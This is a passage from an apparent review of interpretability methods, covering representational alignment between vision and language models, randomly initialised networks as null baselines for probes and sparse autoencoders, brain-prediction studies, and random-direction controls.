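Whether better language models match DINOv2 more closely also depends on k. With a million pairs, this trend disappeared at k = 10 but returned when k was 1% of the pool. Koepke and colleagues therefore interpret the "local" agreement that remained after calibration as agreement about broad categories. They also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that the trend levels off. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the models that Huh and colleagues had used predicted the alignment of newer models worse than guessing their average alignment.

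Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to scale, because an input's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger pool, so matching them depends on finer distinctions. They measured the slope of overlap against pool size on logarithmic axes, where chance overlap has a slope of −1. Overlap barely fell between Pythia models that differed only in their random seed (median slope −0.01). The median slope was −0.21 between two vision models and −0.57 between a vision model and a language model. The two papers agree that vision and language models share coarse neighbourhoods far more than fine ones, and that overlaps from pools of different sizes are comparable only if k is the same fraction of the pool.

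*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) supports this with a different method. It groups the inputs into clusters and finds that vision and language models align much more strongly on the cluster centres than on the inputs within a cluster. The first ten principal components of each model captured most of the alignment.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues that larger-scale structure converges too. It compares minimum spanning trees, which join all n inputs with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. It reports that the trees of vision and language models become more alike as the models grow, although the convergence is weaker when link lengths must also agree.

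However, a minimum spanning tree contains a lot of local information because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If that link were missing, adding it and removing the longer first link on the input's existing path to that neighbour would shorten the tree. Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links make up about 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that a vision model's tree shares with a language model's. The other links overlapped more than expected by chance in at least 93% of model pairs, so the models share some larger-scale structure. But the increase with model size was not significant in the BLOOMZ family (p = 0.23).

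Koepke and colleagues also measured how similar two good models of the same kind are, which gives an upper reference point to compare with the chance level. On ImageNet photographs with long written descriptions, the CKA between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of the CKA between vision models. The same ratio was only 51% to 58% for the rank correlation between models' pairwise distances. Three components accounted for about 80% of the CKA, so a CKA near the upper reference point mostly reflects agreement on the broadest distinctions between images.

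## What a randomly initialised network already represents

Two untrained networks that receive the same texts can have similar activations, because random weights preserve much of the input's structure. Researchers therefore run their analysis on a randomly initialised network to find out how much of a result comes from the input and the architecture.

### How random layers preserve their input

In an untrained transformer with random token embeddings, a token gets the same embedding each time it appears, and in a wide model the embeddings of different tokens are nearly orthogonal. If each sentence is represented by the average of its token embeddings, "The film was wonderful" and "a film was wonderful" have a cosine of about 0.75 because they share three of their four words. "The train was late" shares two words with the first sentence, for a cosine of about 0.5, and "she missed her bus"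 shares none, for a cosine near 0.

Now pass these averages through a random layer that multiplies them by a matrix of independent normal numbers and sets the negative results to zero. If the layer is wide, the new cosine depends only on the angle θ between the two inputs:

new cosine = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

| Words shared with the first sentence | Cosine before | After one random layer | After five |
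|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| None | 0 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

Random layers keep the order of the similarities but bring their values closer together. A layer of finite width also adds a random error to each cosine, and in a deep stack these errors can hide the remaining differences. The residual stream slows the loss of these differences because each layer adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it.

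A linear probe can use the information that survives to classify sentiment. If a 20-word text contains "wonderful" once, the inner product of the text's average vector with the vector for "wonderful" is about 0.05 (1/20). Without the word it is about zero, and in 768 dimensions the other words add a random error of only 0.008. The probe can therefore detect the word from the network's representation and learn from labelled reviews that the word signals praise.

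A randomly initialised network does not always account for all of a trained network's score above chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the individual coordinates of language models, using a detection score for which 0.5 is chance. Trained Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.80 and its randomly initialised version scored 0.61. None of the 175 features tested reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 in the random versions of Qwen and Gemma, but 11 did in the random version of Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the random networks' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that pass through the random layers. It used only one random seed per model, so it does not show how much the random scores vary between seeds.

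### Versions of the control

"Randomly initialised" can mean several different nulls. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) defined four of the nulls below to test sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists the other two.

| Version | What it keeps from the trained network | What a difference from the trained network shows |
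|---|---|---|
| Weights at step 0, before any training | Architecture and the actual starting weights | Training changed the result in some way |
| All weights redrawn with the trained mean and variance | Also the typical size of each weight matrix | The arrangement of the weights matters, beyond their size |
| The same, with trained embeddings kept | Also what training taught the network about individual tokens | The layers add something to the embeddings |
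| One block redrawn | Everything outside that block | The result depends on that block |
| A partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network learned early | The result needs later training |
| Trained weights, with a fresh random vector for every token occurrence | All the weights except the input embeddings | The result depends on consistent token identities |

The step-0 weights, saved before any training, are in principle the cleanest null. Pythia's developers released theirs, but many developers do not. When these weights are unavailable, researchers usually run the software library's default initialisation, which may differ from the one the developers used.

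Redrawing a weight matrix with the trained mean and variance preserves its overall size but not how much it stretches different directions. Suppose a 768 × 768 matrix has entries that average zero, and its strongest direction accounts for 10% of the sum of their squares. A redraw keeps the sum but spreads it over all directions, so the most the matrix can stretch a vector falls by a factor of about 4.4. A trained network's few dominant directions will therefore usually stand out against this null, even if they have nothing to do with the concept under study.

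### Why the scale of the weights matters

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, show how much the scale of the weights can change a random network. They took eight trained models from five architecture families, kept the embeddings and final normalisation, and replaced the weights inside the blocks with random weights at various scales. At each layer, they measured how far a document's average activation lies from those of other documents, relative to the variation among its own tokens, and the effective dimension of that variation.

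Of 156 random runs, 58 ended in what Song and colleagues call collapse, where the tokens of a document vary along few directions and documents lie far apart. Another 90 ended in noise, where the tokens spread over many directions and documents are hard to tell apart. The remaining eight ended in the small region that all eight trained models occupied. Small weights mostly led to collapse and large ones to noise.

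Attention is a plausible mechanism. With small initial weights, the inner products that set the attention weights are close to zero, so every token attends about equally to all the tokens it can see. Each token then receives nearly the same average, which makes the tokens of a document more similar. With large initial weights, the inner products vary widely, and each token copies from a few arbitrary others. Song and colleagues connect these two outcomes to "rank collapse" and "entropy collapse", which theorists had already described in random transformers.

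In the runs that set the normalisation gains to 1, the outcome switched from collapse to noise between scales of 0.014 and 0.04. The Hugging Face library's default scale for these architectures is 0.02, so the most convenient random baseline falls within that range. At that default, the 24 runs typically lay a factor of 24 from their group's average position, compared with a factor of 1.2 for the trained models. A trained model could therefore have a higher effective dimension than one random baseline but a lower one than another. A researcher who reports a difference in geometry should try several scales, or use the redrawn weights that match the trained ones in size.

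Using a partly trained checkpoint as the baseline avoids having to choose a scale. Song and colleagues followed Pythia-1.4B through its 143,000 training steps and found that it changed from the untrained pattern to the trained one between steps 256 and 512. A checkpoint from step 1,000 therefore already shows the trained pattern but has learned very little, so it is a demanding null for claims that a geometric pattern reflects knowledge.

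### Saliency maps, probes and control tasks

Image researchers used random networks as controls before this became common in work on language models. A saliency map is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's weights with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps followed the edges of objects, which are in the image regardless of the weights. A map that barely depends on the weights cannot explain what the network learned, even if it looks sensible.

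Probing studies ran into a related problem at about the same time, when several groups found that probes reached high accuracy on sentence encoders with random weights. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang addressed the part of the problem that comes from the probe itself. They built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a randomly chosen label, such as a part of speech, and keeping that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising each word's label, so they defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A flexible probe with high accuracy on both tasks gives little evidence about the representation.

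Unlike a control task, an ordinary label shuffle assigns labels to examples at random, so a probe can learn nothing that carries over to new examples, and held-out accuracy stays near chance whatever the network. *To See or To Please* (2026) used probes to separate the activations of vision-language models that saw an image from those of models that did not, with at least 99% accuracy. To answer the objection that any two kinds of input might be separable, it randomly labelled 1,000 activations from the normal condition and found chance accuracy at every layer of three models. But the two random halves came from one distribution, so they could not have been separable. Running the original probe on untrained copies of the models would have tested the objection.

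A random projection, like a randomly initialised layer, keeps part of the information in its input, so it is not a chance baseline. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains probes on 64 random combinations of activation coordinates and, for this reason, treats the result as a comparison with a compressed representation.

### Film reviews in a random BERT

In the language-model version of its salmon study, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights, averaged each sentence's activations, and correlated the principal components of every layer with the sentiment label. Some components had p-values below 0.05, as about one in 20 would by chance. The researchers expect that these correlations would no longer be significant after a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

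A probe on the same activations also classified sentiment better than chance. No correction for multiple tests can remove this kind of result, because randomly initialised BERT carries information about the words in a review, so changing the conclusion requires a different baseline.

The paper's formal test supplies that baseline. The researchers train a new probe on each random network, and the accuracies of these probes form the null distribution for the usual empirical p-value. Twenty random networks are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. The paper applies the test, with 100 random networks, to the sentiment comparison described earlier and to two other tasks.

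| Task and model | Random null | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, BERT | All weights random | No layer distinguishable from the null |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences, BERT | All weights random | Only the middle layers above the null |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160M | Blocks random, trained embeddings kept | Final layers about 25 standard deviations above the null |

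In the sentiment task, the trained model's advantage over the random networks grew towards the later layers but did not reach statistical significance. This could reflect a real effect that 1,000 sentences were too few to establish. The paper points out that its part-of-speech result does not mean that the outer layers lack grammatical information. Most words are usually used as one part of speech, so a probe that can identify a word can usually predict its part of speech.

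In the place task, a large test statistic accompanied a modest improvement. Pythia's trained blocks did only slightly better than random ones, yet the difference came to 25 standard deviations because the random networks gave nearly identical scores. A probe on the trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. This fell to about 38% at the last layer after the embeddings passed through random blocks, so the embeddings alone were a harder baseline to beat.

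### Random transformers that learn to add

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, measured what two-layer transformers can do when their layers stay frozen at their random starting values and training changes only the embeddings and the output matrix. They compared this with full training and with training the output matrix alone.

| Task | Embeddings and output trained, width 1,024 | The same, width 16 | Full training, width 16 | Output only, width 1,024 |
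|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% | 0.4% |
| Finding a value by its marker | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% | 27.3% |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

The last column is the closest to a linear probe on an untrained network, and its accuracy on modular addition is no better than guessing among 199 answers. Random layers make token identity easy to read out, but here they did not do the same for the sum of two tokens. The random baseline for such a combined quantity should be low, and beating it with a probe on a trained network is better evidence of computation than beating the baseline for sentiment or parts of speech.

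In the first column, where the internal layers were untrained, the embeddings trained for modular addition formed circles, as they do in fully trained models. The attention patterns in the marker task resembled those of induction heads, which look up what followed an earlier occurrence of a token. So neither the circles nor these attention patterns require trained internal layers. The circles do depend on training the embeddings, so a network at step 0 would not show them.

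Zhong and Andreas attribute the results to subspace selection, in which training picks embeddings that confine the activations to a few dimensions where the random layers already compute the right function. This works only when the target function needs few dimensions, and it is inefficient. In a memorisation test, the frozen model learned 4.5% of the associations and the fully trained one 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a frozen model of width 512 predicted text about as well as a fully trained one of width 32. The frozen model's own stories were mostly grammatical, but their plots made little sense.

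### Untrained networks and the brain

Neuroscientists use language models to predict brain activity, typically by fitting a linear map from a model's activations to brain recordings of people who read or hear the same text. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) found that untrained models explain a significant amount of the signal. A set of random word vectors, with no network, was among the best untrained models. The paper concludes that untrained models mostly capture the similar brain responses that a word evokes in the texts used to fit and to test the map. The linear map learns the response to each frequent word, much as the sentiment probe learns the value of "wonderful". Training the language models improved the fit in the same brain regions for every architecture.

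Later work also finds that training improves prediction. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) used recordings from electrodes inside the brain. Trained networks predicted the signal better than random ones at all 278 electrodes in the comparison, by 0.107 in correlation on average. The paper concludes that experience is necessary to predict neural activity. This goes too far, because the higher scores show only that training helps, and the earlier study found that untrained models can predict some of the signal.

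*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compares the distances between a model's activations for different stimuli with the distances between brain responses, controlling for stimulus length and the distances in an untrained GPT. A model trained by prediction still aligned broadly with the brain in both of its layers. A control model trained by policy gradient, which learns from reward, showed no alignment above the threshold despite high accuracy on its task. Training by itself was therefore not enough to produce this alignment in the experiment, which a comparison with only an untrained model could not have shown.

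The size of the gap also depends on how much training the comparison model has had. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites work by Hosseini and colleagues in which models trained on 100 million words matched brain data nearly as well as models trained on billions. Much of the improvement in brain prediction may therefore come early in training, so a lightly trained model would be a stricter baseline than a random one.

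### Is a random network a fair null?

One objection to random baselines is that random networks are too unlike trained ones to be informative. Song and colleagues' results support this, since almost none of their random networks had the geometry of a trained one. A difference between trained and random networks may reflect only that training keeps activations in a workable range. Matching the trained network's weight scale helps, as does resetting a single block or using an early checkpoint, because these baselines stay closer to a working network. None of them fully answers the objection, so readers need to know which one a paper used.

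A tie between a trained network and a random one is also easy to misread. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a model trained to assemble drug-like molecules. For every chemical property, probes on an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of probes on the trained model, and for drug-likeness the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Yet only the trained model can generate high-scoring molecules that chemists could synthesise. The tie shows that the probes are insensitive to what training achieved, not that training achieved nothing.

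The opposite complaint is that the null is too easy to beat. Almost any training changes almost any statistic, so with enough data a trained network will differ significantly from random ones on most measures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and calls correcting such artefacts a low bar. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, replaces the random network with a floor, the score a classifier reaches without a language model, using only a simple description of the input. For text, this description is a count of short character or word sequences. Garg then measures what share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score the probe covers.

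In the board game Othello, placing a disc flips some of the opponent's discs. Garg's floor for Othello is based on who placed each disc and ignores the flips. The scores below are accuracies, except in the New York row, which gives the share of variance explained.

| Published claim | Floor from the input | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of translated statements, with a probe trained on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
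| Othello board as own and opponent's discs | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Othello board as black and white discs, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Location of places within New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| A user's age, gender, education and status | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

The first two claims hold up well against the floor, and the other three do not. The claim that Llama 2 represents the coordinates of places worldwide also holds up. Character sequences in the place names alone explain 61% of the variance, but the published probes explain 63% to 77% of what remains, both worldwide and for places in the United States. The conversations used to test user attributes were written to reveal those attributes, so the tie in the last row does not show whether the model represents its user. The floor also depends on the description and the classifier, and a richer version of either could raise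 it.

An explanation of a network's behaviour may not be the only one that fits, even if it beats every random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off one unit changes nothing, so a researcher could report either unit alone as the mechanism and fit the data perfectly. The researcher would discover that the output depends on both units only by setting one unit to 1 while the input is 0.

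## Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from activations alone, and the researcher works out afterwards what each latent represents, whereas a probe is trained on labels the researcher chooses in advance. This makes apparent meaning easier to find in an untrained network with an autoencoder than with a probe.

### Training the autoencoder

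For an activation x, the autoencoder computes a strength for each of its m latents. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' directions in proportion to those strengths:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

The matrix W has one row per latent, b and c are learned offsets, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each direction dᵢ has length 1. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations to minimise

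‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises total strength, which pushes most latents to zero on any one input, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. The directions need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling the length of every direction and halving every strength. A common alternative, the TopK autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation.

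Neither the reconstruction objective nor the sparsity objective depends on what the network does with the activation. A sparse autoencoder will do well on any vectors that are approximately sums of a few directions, whatever produced them.

### Descriptions and scores

Dictionaries often have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers use language models to describe them. Bills and colleagues introduced the usual procedure in 2023. A language model reads text on which a unit is active and writes a description of the unit. The description is then given to a model, which uses it to predict the unit's activity on new text. The auto-interpretability score measures how well these predictions match the unit's actual activity.

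Bricken and colleagues showed Claude 2 up to 49 examples for each latent and asked it to describe the latent. In a fresh session, Claude used the description to predict how strongly the latent would activate on each token of 60 other examples. The score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Predicting every activation strength takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests in 2024 that take less. In detection, the language model identifies which texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, it receives texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Researchers summarise either test with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct example ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

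If a latent is active only on the word "papers", the description "the word *papers*" predicts its activations almost perfectly. The score measures how easy a pattern is to describe, and an easily described pattern may not result from training.

### A one-layer model with shuffled weights

As a random control for their one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model, and scored its latents in three ways.

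Heap and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that auto-interpretability scores can separate random from trained one-layer models. But on the score based on activations, Bricken and colleagues report a higher median for the shuffled model's latents than for the trained model's. Many of the shuffled model's latents were active on a single token, which makes them easy to describe.

The other two scores favoured the trained model. One measures whether a latent's description also fits the tokens that the latent makes more likely to come next. Claude judged 100 tokens per latent, half promoted by the latent and half chosen at random. The median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained model's latents, 0.53 for its neurons and 0.5 for the shuffled model's latents. The shuffled model's chance-level score is expected, because its output weights were random too. The 0.74 is still informative about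 the trained model, although Claude had seen each latent's ten most promoted tokens when it wrote the description. The other score was assigned by a person, and it favoured the trained model partly because the scoring guide gave points for sensible effects on the output.

Bricken and colleagues then separated the latents by type. They called a latent "single-token" if the same token had the highest activation in all 20 of its strongest examples. Among the remaining latents, the trained model's scored higher than the shuffled model's, which scored about as badly as ordinary neurons. The researchers also tried to interpret these latents themselves and could make little sense of them. The median activation score had not shown the difference between the two models because so many latents were single-token.

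### Board games

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, evaluated latents against known facts instead of written descriptions. They used two eight-layer transformers, one trained on chess transcripts and the other on Othello transcripts. A transcript lists only the moves, but the moves determine which piece stands on each square, so they could check whether any latent tracks a fact such as "there is a knight on f3".

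Coverage and board reconstruction measure how well an autoencoder's latents capture the state of a game board. Coverage is the best F1 score any latent achieves for each fact about the board, averaged over all the facts. F1 combines the share of a latent's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. Board reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find latents whose detections of a fact are correct at least 95% of the time, then uses those latents to rebuild the boards of 1,000 other games.

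| Activations from | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, autoencoder | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Trained network, autoencoder | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Trained network, linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage uses the score of the best latent out of thousands for each fact, so its chance level is well above zero. The random network gives that chance level, as a maximum-statistic null would. A high reconstruction score is much harder to get by chance because the selected latents also have to work on games that weren't used to select them.

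Heap and colleagues attribute the clear separation to the data. In language, rare words carry specific meanings, so a sparse pattern in the input is often meaningful. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

The scoring method is another likely reason. Karvonen and colleagues recorded activations only at the token just before White's move. In chess notation, White's move always follows a move number and a full stop, so that token carries very little information about the board, and a single-token latent would be useless. Comparing board games with language changes both the data and the score, so it can't show which matters more.

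In *The Signs Were Always There*, a search for named features in raw coordinates scored lower on random networks than on trained ones. A search without named features found nothing in the random Qwen and Gemma models and one candidate in the random Mistral. The candidate responded to "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding", and the paper rejected it as incoherent. This coherence filter would not solve the problem that Bricken and colleagues found, because a single-token latent would pass it.

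### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at many layers, using 100 million tokens of text. Each dictionary had 64 latents per model dimension (262,144 for the largest model), and 32 could be active at once. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a different null, randomising parts of the autoencoder instead.

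They compared the trained network with four of the versions described earlier. Three are random: the step-0 weights, fully redrawn weights, and redrawn weights with the trained embeddings kept. The fourth, trained weights with fresh random embeddings, was a negative control because its activations could not consistently reflect the text.

For each network and layer, the researchers drew 100 latents at random. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of them and performed the fuzzing and detection tests. In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the trained network and the three random networks overlapped at the layers tested, while the control scored near chance. The trained and random networks were also closer to each other than to the control on the usual measures of reconstruction quality.

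The paper's text reports that the random versions of the smallest models score relatively low, and that the gap between random and trained networks narrows as the models grow. But the captions of the small models' curves emphasise how similar the networks are, so the gap in small models is probably modest. Overlapping curves are also compatible with a small real advantage for the trained network, because the sample of latents is limited. If latents' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.15, an average over 100 latents has a standard error of 0.015, and two networks could differ by 0.04 without a clear separation.

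The result held when the researchers trained some autoencoders on a billion tokens, and when they varied the dictionary size and the number of active latents in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-1B, a tiny dictionary, twice the model's width and with only four active latents, reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard dictionary but had similar description scores. The description score does detect some failures, as it fell sharply in the later layers with only a million training tokens.

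One popular measure of autoencoder quality depends on how well the network predicts the next token. Researchers compare how much the predictions worsen when they replace the activations with their reconstructions and when they replace them with zeros. A random network predicts badly with or without these replacements, so it cannot serve as a baseline for this measure.

### Why random networks give describable latents

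Heap and colleagues propose two explanations. Random layers may preserve sparse structure that text already has, or they may create sparse structure of their own.

The argument for preservation starts with activations of the form x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of many features, most of them near zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the strengths z the same.

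For example, take three features in two dimensions with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and let the random layer's weight matrix W map (a, b) to (2a + b, b). The directions become (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−3, −1). An input with the first feature at strength 4 and the third at strength 1 is (3, −1), which W maps to (5, −1). This equals 4 × (2, 0) + 1 × (−3, −1), so the same features are active at the same strengths. An autoencoder could therefore recover the same sparse description before and after the random layer.

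A ReLU layer breaks this exact argument, but part of it survives. If the layer has no offsets, then for any positive strength s,

ReLU(W(sd)) = s · ReLU(Wd)

Inputs with a single active feature therefore still lie on a ray from the origin after the layer, and only mixtures of features get distorted. This fits a toy example from Heap and colleagues, who compressed three features into two dimensions and passed them through a random two-layer network. They drew the feature strengths from a distribution in which half the values are below 1 and one in 100 is above 99, so one feature usually dominates. When plotted, the inputs form one arm per feature. The outputs also form arms, with fewer points between them, which suggests that random layers may sharpen sparse structure as well as preserve it.

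To test this further, they generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Autoencoders trained on these data recovered the features almost perfectly at suitable penalty values. The features of the random network's outputs are unknown, so they instead measured how sparse an autoencoder's description could be for a given reconstruction accuracy.

The feature data allowed much sparser descriptions than Gaussian vectors with the same mean and standard deviation, but the difference was much smaller after both had passed through a random network. Random layers thus seem to produce fairly sparse output even from inputs with no sparse structure. Word vectors from GloVe, a method that gives each word one vector, and their Gaussian controls also became easier to describe sparsely after a random network.

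Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation predominates. Their negative control suggests that created structure alone cannot explain the description scores. If a latent is sparse but unrelated to the text, no description will predict its activations. To score well, a latent has to respond consistently to something a reader can see, and in a random transformer the obvious candidate is the token, which has a fixed embedding. Random layers could still help by making the tokens easier for an autoencoder to separate.

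The latents published with the paper support this account. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, the strongest examples of one latent were all on the word "trainers", and other latents responded mostly to "papers", "small" or "tasks". In the trained model, one latent in layer 8 responded to "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic development agencies. Some automatic descriptions were poor for both kinds of network. For example, one latent in a random network had top examples that were all on "Stark", as in Tony Stark, but its description was about people with authority over something.

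### How widely a latent's activity is spread

Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of a latent's activity over tokens. For each token v, let p(v) be its share of the latent's total activation across the latent's strongest examples. Then

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

A latent that is active only on the token "papers" has an entropy of 0. A latent whose activity is spread equally over 20 tokens has an entropy of ln 20, or about 3.0.

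| Network | Description score, Pythia-6.9B | Entropy of activity over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Overlaps with the random networks | Rises with depth |
| Three random versions | Overlap with the trained network | Tends to be lowest, with no similar rise |
| Trained weights, fresh noise embeddings | Near chance | High at every layer |

The rise in entropy with depth is expected if later layers represent more abstract properties, which many different words can express. But high entropy alone is not evidence of abstraction, because the noise control has high entropy too. A latent that activates on arbitrary tokens has high entropy without representing anything.

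Heap and colleagues therefore also plotted entropy against the description score for individual latents. In the random networks, latents that activated on a wider range of tokens had worse scores. The trained network had some latents that activated on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. These latents distinguished it from the random networks, which the average score had not done. This agrees with what Bricken and colleagues found after setting aside the single-token latents.

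Entropy values are comparable only when researchers compute them the same way. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, count the positions where a latent is active, regardless of how strongly it activates. Suppose a latent activates at strength 45 on five occurrences of "small" and at strength 1 on one occurrence each of 25 other tokens. Its entropy is 0.65 when weighted by strength, which makes it look like a single-token latent, but 3.13 when computed from counts, which makes it look broad.

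### What follows for trained models

Heap and colleagues show that a high average description score is not enough to infer that an autoencoder has discovered learned features. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained transformers, and their result does not count against a particular latent for which there is other evidence.

The evidence for one latent from Bricken and colleagues' trained model, for example, does not depend on the average description score. The latent responds to DNA sequences, and its activity correlated at 0.8 with a formula that estimates how DNA-like a string is, although fragments such as "CAT" also occur in ordinary text. It raised the probability of further DNA fragments, and removing it worsened predictions of DNA sequences. An autoencoder trained on a second transformer had a closely matching latent (correlation 0.92).

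The Pythia evidence also comes from only one family of networks and one model that wrote the descriptions. A newer model might write more precise descriptions, but this would not necessarily separate the trained networks from the random ones, since descriptions of single-token latents would improve too.

### Whether latents reappear in a second autoencoder

Gerasimov and colleagues proposed a test that measures how often latents reappear across training runs, without using descriptions. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, each with different random starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another autoencoder if one of that autoencoder's directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. The closest of 16,384 random isotropic directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.14. They called a latent stable if it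 reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

In the trained GPT-2, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. In a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable share was far smaller and unstable latents dominated, across a wide range of cosine thresholds. The random network's latents could still get high detection scores, so stability distinguished the two networks, which descriptions would not reliably have done.

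This is somewhat surprising, because a latent for a common word in a random network ought to reappear in every autoencoder. The dictionary may be too small. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so an autoencoder with 16,384 latents cannot give each token its own, and the autoencoder's starting weights may determine which tokens share a latent. Repeating the test with a larger dictionary would check this. The comparison also covers only one random GPT-2. Given the earlier results on weight scale, it would be useful to try random networks whose weights match the scale of the trained ones.

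Stability depends on the autoencoder as well as the network. In autoencoders trained on the real GPT-2, 5% of latents were unstable with 32 active latents and 12% with 80. Autoencoders with the ordinary strength penalty had less than 1% unstable latents but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Even after 10 billion training tokens, about 8% of latents in the main setting remained unstable. A stability score is therefore meaningful only when compared with a random-network baseline that uses the same autoencoder settings.

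Unstable latents in the trained model resembled those that Heap and colleagues found in random networks. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time and phrases 4% of the time, compared with 11% and 32% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents changed the reconstruction and the network's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity.

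An unstable latent can still reflect real structure. The directions of unstable latents occupied a smaller subspace than those of stable ones, and that subspace was similar from one autoencoder to the next. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 known features shared a two-dimensional plane. The autoencoders recovered the plane itself, but the features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each autoencoder learned a different set. Discarding every unstable latent would therefore remove some of the network's real structure.

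## Learned directions against random ones

Researchers test whether particular directions in a trained network matter by comparing them with random directions in the same activation space, leaving the network unchanged. The directions tested can be the network's neurons or an autoencoder's latents.

### Neurons and rotated axes

Early studies of image classifiers interpreted a neuron by looking at the images that activated it most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared this method with a random baseline. They ranked held-out images by one neuron's activity, and then by the inner product of the whole layer's activation with a random direction, in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, a classifier of photographs. The top images for a random direction looked as closely related as the top images for a neuron. For example,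 the top images for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that meaning belongs to the space as a whole and not to individual neurons.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion with a random-basis null. They used images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with 1,197 visual concepts. For each neuron, they marked the 0.5% of image locations where it was most active. The neuron counted as a detector of a concept if the overlap between the marked area and the concept's area exceeded 4% of their union. A layer's score was the number of different concepts its neurons detected.

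They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The rotated axes detected 80% fewer concepts than the neurons, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. The next layer could undo the rotation, so it removes no information and need not change the network's accuracy. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in detected concepts for both networks it tested.

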